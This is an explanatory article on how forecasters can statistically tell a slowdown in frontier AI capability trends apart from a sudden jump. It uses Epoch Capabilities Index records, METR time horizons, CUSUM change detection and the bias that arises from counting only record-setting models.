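# Detecting a slowdown in AI capability trends versus detecting a sudden jump

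## What frontier metrics measure and what counts as a change of pace

Frontier metrics track the most capable AI systems over time. Forecasters rely heavily on two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule) into one score per model. The time horizon, from the Berkeley nonprofit METR, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both have risen for years, so forecasters extend the trends to guess what later systems will be able to do. They also have to decide when a trend has changed.

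A forecaster has to decide how much to change the forecast when one model arrives far above the trend line, and how much to change it when four months pass and no new model beats the best existing one.

Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, it would have been roughly six and a half hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

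Progress can be faster than usual and still fall short of what a forecaster thought possible, so whether a result counts as a surprise depends on the pace the forecaster had assumed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically.

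### How the ECI is built

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%, and the frontier moves from one end to the other within years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to stitch easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale, and the ECI is the continuously updated version of their method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they assume that

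score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α × (C − D) is 1 the predicted score is 73%, at 2 it is 88%, and at 4 it is 98%, so equal gains in capability add less and less to the score near the top. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty: when they are all about equally hard, scores shoot up over a narrow range of capability.

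A fitting procedure then estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The units are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The scale therefore has to be fixed at two points, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains in its notes on the index that a rate in points per year means nothing by itself, but a change in that rate means faster or slower progress. This interpretation assumes that the scale is even, so that a rise from 140 to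 150 is as large an achievement as a rise from 100 to 110.

Scores also drift a little, even when the AI models themselves haven't changed, because Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model whenever new results come in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.06 points in the data of 1 September 2026, and a later comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, lists it at 162.

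### How the time horizon is built

METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled contractors who attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version in use until the autumn of 2026 had 228 tasks. METR had no usable human timing for 29% of them and used an expert's value instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

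An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length).

The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If a = 7 and b = 1, with length in minutes, the curve crosses 50% at 2⁷ = 128 minutes and predicts 73% success on tasks half that long and 27% on tasks twice that long. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them; agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they manage. The 50% is an average, and success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

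Horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters plot them on a log scale and measure the slope in doublings per year. But equal multiples may not reflect equal gains in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the log of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let that line curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On their curve, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A run of quick doublings between 2 and 30 minutes could therefore look like a speed-up even if the underlying ability had risen at its usual rate.

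The slope of METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the slope, because it would shift old and new models together. An error that grew with task length would affect the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. Such an error is possible because METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks.

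A gap on METR's chart can simply mean that METR measured few models in that period. METR does not measure every notable model, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent releases without a time-horizon estimate. It also warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did poorly on some of the new tasks, which call for judgement. For example, when AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

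The ECI has a similar limit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation sets for employees. So a change of pace on either metric is primarily a change in performance on the kind of task that metric contains.

### Why trends run through records, and where they stand

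Companies release many models that are not meant to be their best. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.55 on the ECI, and twelve days later the small, cheap GPT-5.4 Nano, which scores 146.29. A trend line through all releases would flatten whenever companies released more small models, even if the best systems were improving as fast as ever. Forecasters tracking the best systems therefore usually fit the trend to records, meaning models that score higher at release than every earlier model.

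Epoch AI's fit to the September 2026 data has two such lines. One covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, and the frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, based on 13 records. The other line covers non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rose by 6 points a year, based on 10 records. Each line counts records only within its own group, so GPT-4.5 is a record on the second line at 137.63, though o1 had already reached 142.67. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines this acceleration across several metrics.

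According to Newsroom America, the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's chart before the November 2026 update. That is an eightfold increase per year. The two metrics roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, and at that rate 14 points a year would be one doubling every 4.3 months. Neither metric uses release dates to calculate model scores, so the steadiness of the trends is a finding rather than a product of the methods.

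Individual records scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI publishes a band that should contain the next record nine times in ten. On 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48, the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9. Those 8 points equal nearly seven months of progress at the current slope. A model that scored 167 that day would have been above the band. A slowdown would have taken longer to detect, because the lower edge did not reach Fable 5's score until 17 September. For those hundred days, even a model that barely beat Fable 5 would have looked consistent with the old trend.

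### Four kinds of change

The table shows a metric that rises steadily by 3 points a quarter and four ways it could depart from that trend after the third quarter. The end of the third quarter is the breakpoint.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 150 | 153 | 156 | 159 | 162 | 165 |
| Jump | 150 | 153 | 156 | 165 | 168 | 171 |
| Speed-up | 150 | 153 | 156 | 162 | 168 | 174 |
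| Slowdown | 150 | 153 | 156 | 157 | 158 | 159 |
| Stall | 150 | 153 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |

A jump is a sudden rise in level, visible in one release. In the table, the metric gains 9 points in one quarter and then returns to gaining 3. A speed-up is a lasting increase in slope, here from 3 points a quarter to 6. A slowdown is a lasting decrease in slope, here to 1 point a quarter, and a stall is a slowdown to a slope of zero.

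A slowdown and a jump differ in both direction and shape. A slowdown lowers the slope of the trend, while a jump raises its level. The jump in the table immediately puts the metric 6 points above the old trend. The slowdown puts it 2 points below in the fourth quarter and doesn't open a gap of 6 until the sixth. Much of that delay comes from the shape of the change rather than its direction, because a speed-up also starts small. Comparing a slowdown with a speed-up of the same size isolates the effect of direction, and comparing a jump with a speed-up isolates the effect of shape. A sudden fall in level, the exact opposite of a jump, rarely happens at the frontier because the old best model still exists when a worse one comes out.

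A real change can combine a jump in level with a change in slope. On Epoch AI's two lines, the level rises by nearly 5 points when reasoning models arrive in September 2024, and the slope also becomes steeper. One release is not enough to tell these cases apart. A fourth-quarter score of 162 might be the first point of a lasting speed-up, a 3-point jump after which the old slope resumes, or a lucky result.

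### False alarms, power, delay and likelihood ratios

Any rule for declaring a change will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a forecaster divides time into four-month periods and declares a slowdown whenever a period passes without a record. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one period in twenty has no record at the normal pace, and one in four has none after the pace has halved. The rule would then produce a false positive in one of every twenty periods at the normal pace, and a false negative in three of every four periods after the slowdown.

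A false alarm is a change declared when none has happened, and here its probability is 5% per period. Power is the probability of detecting a real change, here only 25% per period. Detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. If the periods are independent, the forecaster would wait four periods on average, or sixteen months. A shorter period would cut the delay but cause more false alarms. Among Epoch AI's reasoning records, the longest gap was 104 days, from o1 in December 2024 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. A rule that triggered a slowdown alarm after 90 days without a record would have done so about two weeks before that gap ended, in a period that Epoch AI now fits with a single straight line.

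Detection delays can be much shorter when data are plentiful and the change is abrupt. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Their simulated speed-up had one sharp breakpoint, and they note that real ones may be more gradual.

The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, bears most directly on the forecaster's question. In the invented example, an empty period has a 25% chance at half pace and a 5% chance at normal pace, so the ratio is 5. The forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the updated odds. Someone who gave a slowdown a 10% chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 5 to 9, or about 36%. If empty periods were equally common at both paces, the ratio would be 1, and an empty four-month period should not change the forecast.

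By the same arithmetic, a startling release is only modest evidence of a jump. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which Cotra attributed to a task suite with too few very long tasks. If one treats the lower part of that interval as half of a bell curve on a log scale, the measurement is only about three times as likely if the true horizon is 12 hours as it is if the horizon is the 6.5 hours implied by the long-run pace. Someone who had put the chance of a jump of that size at 10% would raise it to about 25% on this measurement alone.

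## How the size and shape of a change determine the time needed to detect it

An increase in a metric's slope and an equal decrease take the same time to detect if the metric has followed a straight line, its scatter around the line is Gaussian (a bell curve) and new scores arrive on fixed dates. This is true even though a speed-up produces impressive results while a slowdown produces disappointing ones or none at all. In practice the delays differ because the changes have different shapes and sizes, and because real metrics don't fully meet those conditions.

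### Why direction alone makes no difference

Suppose a forecaster knows the old trend line and compares each new record with it. Let x, the record's deviation, be its score minus the line's value on its release date. If the old pace continues, x is pure noise with a standard deviation of σ points. (From here on, σ means this scatter, not the logistic function.) If the slope changes by d points a year, a record released s years after the breakpoint has an expected deviation of d × s.

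The evidence from one record is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, comparing a changed slope with an unchanged one. With Gaussian noise,

log likelihood ratio = d·s·x/σ² − d²·s²/(2σ²).

Logarithms are convenient here because the evidence from independent records simply adds up. If the slope really has changed, x equals d·s plus some noise e, and the formula becomes

d²·s²/(2σ²) + d·s·e/σ².

Replacing d with −d turns a speed-up into an equal slowdown. The first term, the average evidence, stays the same because it contains only d². The second term, which is luck, changes sign, but its distribution stays the same because the noise is equally likely to be up or down by any given amount. Evidence for a slowdown of 7 points a year therefore builds up exactly as fast, and as erratically, as evidence for a speed-up of the same size.

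Flipping the chart over the old trend line turns every speed-up into an equal slowdown and leaves the noise looking the same. Any test for one therefore works as a test for the other, with the same false alarm rate, power and delay.

Engineers who monitor machines for wear face the same problem, since a failing part can make a sensor's readings drift up or down. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) derives a formula for the detection delay when many sensors are monitored at once. The formula uses only the square of each sensor's slope change, divided by the variance of that sensor's noise, so it gives the same delay for upward and downward changes of the same size.

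The argument fails if large deviations are more common on one side of the trend line than the other. Epoch AI's band for the next ECI record is lopsided in this way. On 9 June 2026 the band extended 5.0 points above the line but only 3.0 below it, and by the end of the year these distances grow to 6.4 and 3.7. A forecaster who used the band as an alarm would react to a smaller deviation below the line than above it, so on this metric the shape of the noise makes a slowdown easier to detect than a jump of the same size.

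### How evidence builds up after a jump and after a change of slope

A jump of D points moves the next record D points away from the old trend line. After one record, the signal (the expected deviation divided by the scatter, σ) is D/σ. If the new level lasts, averaging n records reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the signal grows to D√n/σ.

After a change of slope, the first records still lie close to the old line. A record s years after the breakpoint has a signal of d·s/σ. The best test gives each deviation a weight proportional to the time since the breakpoint, and its squared signal is the sum of the squared signals of the individual records. If r records arrive per year, that sum is approximately an integral:

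squared signal ≈ ∫₀ˢ r·(d·u/σ)² du = d²·r·s³/(3σ²).

The s³ factor matters most. Waiting twice as long after a change in slope gives twice as many records, and their squared signals are four times as large on average, so the total is eight times as large. Evidence of the change is therefore very weak at first and then builds quickly.

To find the delay, set the squared signal equal to whatever value K the test requires and solve for s:

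s = (3Kσ² / (r·d²))^(1/3).

The delay is proportional to d^(−2/3), where d is the size of the change, so a change half as large takes about 1.6 times as long to detect. Doubling the number of records per year shortens the delay by only about a fifth.

Simulations by Cao and colleagues fit this rule well. They monitored 100 data streams, 10 of which changed slope, with a threshold that gave a false alarm once in 5,000 observations on average. When they made the slope change nine times as large, the average delay fell from 54 observations to just under 13, a factor of 4.25. The rule predicts a factor of 9^(2/3), or about 4.3.

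Detecting a jump of size D takes Kσ²/D² records, so a jump half as large takes four times as many. A large jump shows at once, but a small one can take longer to establish than a slowdown, because its gap from the old trend never widens and so each record adds the same small amount of evidence.

Forecasters can also lose much of the evidence by looking at the gain from one record to the next. At the ECI's current pace, the average gain between records is about 2 points. If the pace halved and records came as often as before, it would be about 1 point. That difference is hard to see in any single gain, because each gain contains the noise of two scores and so has a scatter of about 1.6 points. In practice, o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3. Comparing each record with the old trend line works much better because the shortfall accumulates. Three records after a halving,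 the shortfall would be about 3 points, with a scatter of only 1.2. Cao and colleagues found the same problem in simulated aircraft-engine data, where a visible drift almost disappeared once they took differences between successive readings.

### Why slowdowns are smaller than speed-ups

The time needed to detect a change in trend depends on how many points per year the slope gains or loses. Doubling the ECI's slope from 14 points a year to 28 adds 14, while halving it to 7 removes only 7. A halving therefore takes about 1.6 times as long to detect as a doubling. An increase by half, from 14 to 21, is the same size as a halving.

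The frontier doesn't fall, so the largest possible slowdown is a stall, which removes all 14 points a year from the slope. No slowdown can be easier to detect than that. A speed-up has no such limit, and the detection delay would keep shrinking as the slope increased, until the next record alone was enough.

The slower the existing trend, the less its slope can fall, which makes a slowdown harder to detect. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rose by about 6.4 points a year, with a scatter of 2.0 points and 4.6 records a year. By the calculation used below for the newer trend, a stall on that line would have taken about 10 months to detect, and a halving of its slope about 16 months.

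### Delays on the Epoch Capabilities Index

For the newer trend, a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning records in Epoch AI's published table has a slope of 14.2 points a year, with a scatter of 1.16 points around the line. The records span 635 days and average 6.9 a year, or one every 53 days.

A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm flags a change when the combined deviation exceeds 1.64 standard deviations. For 90% power, the expected signal has to be 1.28 standard deviations above that threshold, or 2.93 in all. The required squared signal K is therefore 8.6.

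| Change in pace | New slope (points a year) | Detection delay (months) | Records in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 43 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Doubling | 28 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Increase by half | 21 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Decrease by a quarter | 11 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Halving | 7 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Stall | 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

A jump must be about 3.4 points, or roughly three months of normal progress, to be detectable in one release with the same reliability. None of the 13 records is more than 2.2 points from the fitted line. A lasting jump of 1.9 points would take as long to detect as a halving of the slope, and a jump of 1 point would take about 12 records, or 20 months.

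The formula treats records as a continuous flow, which is crude when there are only two or three, but counting them one at a time gives similar answers. Suppose the pace halves on the day of a record and new records follow every 53 days. The test then has 22% power after the first new record, 63% after the second and 95% after the third, which arrives a little over five months after the change. If the pace instead doubles or stalls, the power is 55% at the first record and 99% at the second.

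The most serious approximation is that scores keep arriving at the same rate. A slowdown makes new records rarer, and a complete stall would produce none, so the slowdown figures assume that companies keep releasing their best attempt every 53 days and that the forecaster counts it even if it breaks no record. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the old line and the breakpoint exactly and runs only one test. Finally, it assumes that the scatter is Gaussian, unchanged by the new pace and independent from one record to the next.

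The delays in the table depend on these assumptions, so they are closer to best cases than to what a forecaster should expect. Epoch AI's band allows for uncertainty in the trend and in the scores themselves, which Epoch estimates by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. In June 2026, a record had to be 5 points above the line to fall outside that band, compared with 1.9 points for a 5% test that counts only the scatter. The comparison between a halving and a doubling is more reliable than either delay, since a larger scatter would lengthen both by the same factor.

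### Watching continuously with CUSUM

A forecaster doesn't know in advance when the pace will change, so the test has to run all the time. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published a rule for this called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It works as follows:

1. Choose a change to look for, and calculate the log likelihood ratio of each new observation, comparing that change with no change.
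2. Add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

The average observation lowers the total before a change and raises it afterwards. Until a change occurs, the resets keep the total near zero. Without them, years of normal data would push it far below zero, and the evidence for a change would have to offset that deficit before it could trigger an alarm. Resetting also removes the need to know the breakpoint, because the total always equals the evidence counted from whichever starting date makes it largest.

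The rule is designed to detect a lasting drop of one standard deviation (σ), or 1.16 points, below the trend line. Six ECI records each add −x/σ − ½ to the total, where x is the record's deviation from the trend line. The total was zero before the first record.

| Record | Deviation from the line (points) | Evidence for a drop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | −2.15 | +1.35 | 1.35 |
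| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | −1.01 | +0.37 | 1.72 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | +0.11 | −0.59 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | −0.92 | +0.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | +0.32 | −0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | +1.58 | −1.86 | 0 |

The total peaked at 1.72 in November 2025, when the two latest scores were e^1.72, or 5.6, times as probable after a drop as at the old level. Five months later the total was back at zero. The line is fitted to all 13 records, including those after November 2025, so a forecaster working that month would have calculated somewhat different deviations.

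Whether 1.72 should have raised an alarm depends on how often the forecaster can tolerate false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that a threshold of log γ (the natural logarithm) guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. For an average of at most one false alarm every five years, or every 34.5 records, the threshold would be 3.5. The ECI total reached about half of that.

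### How fast any rule can be

The same threshold gives an estimate of the delay. Let I be the average evidence for the change that each observation provides once the change has happened. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. An alarm requires log γ units of evidence and each observation supplies I of them, so

detection delay ≈ log γ / I.

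The delay is in observations if I is measured per observation, and in years if I is measured per year. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or piece of a word) after that point provides about 3.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay is log 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

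Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged rules by their average delay in the worst case, where the breakpoint and the data before it make detection slowest. He proved that no rule can do much better than log γ / I as false alarms become very rare, and that CUSUM reaches this limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure, even when false alarms are not especially rare. Both results assume that the forecaster knows the distributions before and after the change. In theory, not knowing the size of the change adds surprisingly little delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he found rules that reach the same limit for every possible size within a broad family of distributions, again when false alarms are very rare.

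For a lasting jump with Gaussian noise, I is D²/(2σ²) per record. A jump of 3.4 points gives an I of 4.3 per record, more than the 3.5 needed to limit false alarms to one in five years, so a single record is usually enough. A jump of 1.16 points gives 0.5 per record, so detecting it takes about seven records, or a year.

A change of slope has no constant I, because each record supplies more evidence than the last. The accumulated evidence after s years is d²·r·s³/(6σ²), again half the squared signal. Setting it equal to log γ gives

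s = (6σ²·log γ / (r·d²))^(1/3),

which is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single data stream, converted from observations to years. With one false alarm in five years, the ECI delays come to 3.3 months for a doubling or a stall and 5.2 months for a halving. These are averages, and the theory behind them is exact only for very rare false alarms, so they are rough guides when two or three records decide the matter.

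The delay in detecting a change of slope grows only with the cube root of the threshold, so a stricter threshold adds little to it. If the forecaster accepts only one false alarm in twenty years, the threshold rises from 3.5 to 4.9. The delay for a small jump grows in proportion, by 39%, while the delay for a change of slope grows by only 12%, to 3.7 months for a stall and 5.8 months for a halving.

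A forecaster can detect a change without guessing its shape correctly. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, a rule designed for jumps detected changes of slope almost as quickly as a rule designed for slopes, but was much worse at estimating when the change had begun. Watching several metrics at once also speeds up detection, since squared signals from independent metrics add up, but adding a second, equally informative metric would shorten the delay by only about a fifth. Using the ECI and the time horizon together would shorten it by less if their errors tend to go in the same direction, as they may when both measure the same models on similar tasks.

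*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extended the delay formula to changes of almost any shape. The delay is the time the expected evidence takes to add up to log γ. If a company releases a model three months ahead of the trend and the rest of the field then catches up along the old trend, the gap closes and later records add almost no evidence, so a detector that hasn't raised an alarm early may never raise one.

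At the other extreme, the gap can grow exponentially, as case numbers do early in a new wave of a pandemic. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the evidence required, more slowly than a cube root. A speed-up in AI could produce such a gap if progress kept accelerating, but a slowdown could not, because the gap below the old ECI line can never widen by more than 14 points a year.

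## How counting only record-breaking models hides a slowdown

A chart of record-breaking models shows a running maximum, the highest score so far, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. When progress speeds up, new points appear on the chart. The chart leaves out models that fall short of the record, so most of the evidence for a slowdown is time that passes without a new point.

The detection delays calculated above for a slowdown on the ECI assumed a usable score every 53 days, whether or not it set a record. A forecaster who counts only record-breaking scores has less data.

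### What the dates of records can show

Suppose a forecaster ignores the scores and looks only at when records arrive. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which records arrive independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year. If the rate changes to θλ and n records arrive in the next T years, the log likelihood ratio for the change is

n·log θ − (θ − 1)·λ·T.

After the change, n averages θλT, so the average evidence per year is

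I = λ·(θ·log θ − θ + 1).

If progress stops completely, θ is 0 and I equals λ. The delay is again log γ / I. The table uses 7 records a year and sets log γ to 3, which allows about one false alarm every 20 records, or every three years.

| Change in the rate of records | New rate (per year) | Evidence per year | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 14 | 0.386λ | 1.1 years |
| Increase by half | 10.5 | 0.108λ | 4.0 years |
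| Halving | 3.5 | 0.153λ | 2.8 years |
| Full stop | 0 | λ | 5 months |

A halving of the rate of new records takes about 2.5 times as long to detect as a doubling, but a complete stop takes less time than either. Much of this is again due to the size of the change, since a halving removes 3.5 records a year while a doubling adds 7. A 50% increase also changes the rate by 3.5 records a year, but it takes longer to detect than a halving because counts vary more at higher rates. So a lack of new records is not inherently weaker evidence than a burst of them.

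However, it takes time to build up. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) applies CUSUM to a hospital's failure rate, using a running total that jumps at each failure and drifts down in between. A forecaster looking for a doubling of the record rate would add 0.69 for each record and subtract 0.58 for each month. Six records in just under two months would take the total from zero to the threshold of 3. For a halving, the forecaster would add 0.29 for each month and subtract 0.69 for each record. That total would take more than ten months to reach 3, even if no records arrived.

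Another problem is that halving a metric's slope doesn't halve the rate of records. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied series that rise by a fixed amount c per entry, plus random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail), the long-run share of entries that set records is 1 − e^(−c), where c is measured in units of the noise's scale.

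Suppose companies release one serious contender a month and 7 in 12 set records. Then c is 0.88. Halving c gives 4.3 records a year and doubling it gives 9.9, whereas proportional changes would give 3.5 and 14. Records would continue even if ability stopped rising, because a lucky score can still beat the old best. By the same formula, noise alone would produce about two records in the first year of a stall.

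The ECI's history also shows a weak link between slope and record rate. The reasoning line is 2.2 times as steep as the non-reasoning line, but records arrived only 1.5 times as often. Dates alone therefore understate both slowdowns and speedups, and under this model a forecaster using only dates would need longer than the table's delays to detect a halving or doubling of the slope.

### How much a silence is worth

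In a Poisson process, a record is as likely on the day after the last one as it is after three months without one. Real records are more evenly spaced. The 12 gaps between the ECI's reasoning records average 53 days with a standard deviation of 26 days, while a Poisson process with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 53.

Part of the reason may be mathematical. In simulations by Franke and colleagues, one record seemed to make another at the next step less likely for several kinds of noise. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) confirmed that records are independent with Gumbel noise but generally not with other kinds. Companies also need time to develop their next model.

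A long gap without a record is stronger evidence of a slowdown when records usually arrive at regular intervals. Suppose 150 days pass without one. Under the Poisson model, 6% of gaps last that long at the normal rate and 24% do at half that rate, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the gaps instead follow a gamma distribution as regular as the observed ones, the figures are 0.4% and 18%, and the ratio is nearly 50. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on the far tail of a curve fitted to only 12 gaps, but the true ratio is probably well above 4.

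If the gaps between records stayed equally regular after a change, the detection delays would fall to about a quarter of their length, or a little over three months for a doubling of the record rate and a little over eight months for a halving. Detecting a halving would still take 2.5 times as long. An alarm for a full stop, set to go off in 5% of normal gaps, would need about 102 days without a new record, so it would have gone off two days before the end of the 104-day gap after o1.

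Biologists face a similar problem when nobody has seen a species for years. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, review tests that calculate how likely the gap since the last sighting would be if the species still existed. If sightings arrive at a constant rate, each of the n sightings is equally likely to fall at any time in a period of T years, so the chance that they all fall within the first t years is (t/T)ⁿ.

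For the ECI, which had 12 records in the 635 days after o1-mini, this chance drops below 5% once 180 days pass without a new record. If the true rate were known, 159 days would be enough. The extra three weeks account for the uncertainty in estimating the rate from the records.

Fewer sightings can also mean that fewer people are looking. In the models that McCrea and colleagues review, the sighting rate depends on how abundant the species is and how much effort goes into finding it, and some methods separate the two. For frontier AI, effort is the number of serious attempts at the record that become public. If companies release no flagship model for five months, the gap is weak evidence of what they could have released.

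### How one lucky score creates a jump and a lull

The series below uses invented measurement errors that add up to zero. True ability rises by exactly 1 point with each release.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 150 | 151 | 152 | 153 | 154 | 155 | 156 | 157 | 158 | 159 |
| Error | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
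| Measured score | 150 | 150 | 153 | 153 | 158 | 154 | 155 | 157 | 156 | 159 |
| Best so far | 150 | 150 | 153 | 153 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 159 |

Release 5 looks like a jump of 5 points. The next four releases set no record, even though each is actually better than release 5, and release 10 beats the old best by only 1 point. Someone looking at the bottom row would see a breakthrough followed by a slowdown, even though the pace had not changed. At the ECI's current slope, the trend line takes an extra 51 days to overtake a record that is 2 points too high.

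The same selection affects every record, because a model is more likely to set one when its score is above the trend, whether through measurement error or because the model is unusually good for its date. In the example of monthly contenders, at the ECI's current slope, the average record is 0.7 points above the trend line through all contenders. If the slope halves, this excess grows to 1.4 points, because with less progress between releases a model has to score further above the trend to beat the old best. The records then hide about 0.7 points of the shortfall, the amount that builds up in roughly five weeks. If the slope doubles instead, the excess shrinks to 0.3 points, which hides less than two weeks of the speed-up.

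GPT-4 may be a real example of a high score followed by a lull. It led the ECI for 352 days, while the median lead among later models was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis. Its score of 126.19 is 3.2 points above the non-reasoning trend line. Claude 3 Opus ended that lead in February 2024, but it beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points and was 2.7 points below the line.

GPT-4's score may be too high. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scores only 121.92 in Epoch AI's September table. But an overestimate would explain little of the lull. Even if the March version had scored the same as the June one, the first model to beat it would have been GPT-4 Turbo, which is listed in the table under January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release.

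A model can also gain or lose the record without any new release. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the top spot on the ECI, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 led again by 0.8 points. So on 2 July, the last record was either 23 or 70 days old, depending on which version of the scores the forecaster used.

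Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Two of the 13 reasoning records, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, beat the previous best by less than half a point. Without them, the longest gap in the series would be 113 days instead of 104.

Doubtful sightings cause the same trouble in extinction research. McCrea and colleagues report that two plausible models of ivory-billed woodpecker sightings lead to different conclusions about whether the bird is extinct. They also cite a finding that sorting sightings into certain and uncertain was more useful than asking experts to rate how reliable each one was. A forecaster could similarly calculate the time since the last record in two ways, once counting every record and once excluding those that beat the previous record by less than a point.

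### How release timing distorts the apparent pace

Companies decide when a model becomes public, so a gap between records partly reflects their schedules. When several strong models come out on the same day, only the best one counts as a record. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both beat the previous best, but neither is on Epoch AI's list because OpenAI released a stronger Pro version of each on the same day. If companies bundled launches this way more often, there would be fewer records even at the same pace of progress, which would look like a slowdown.

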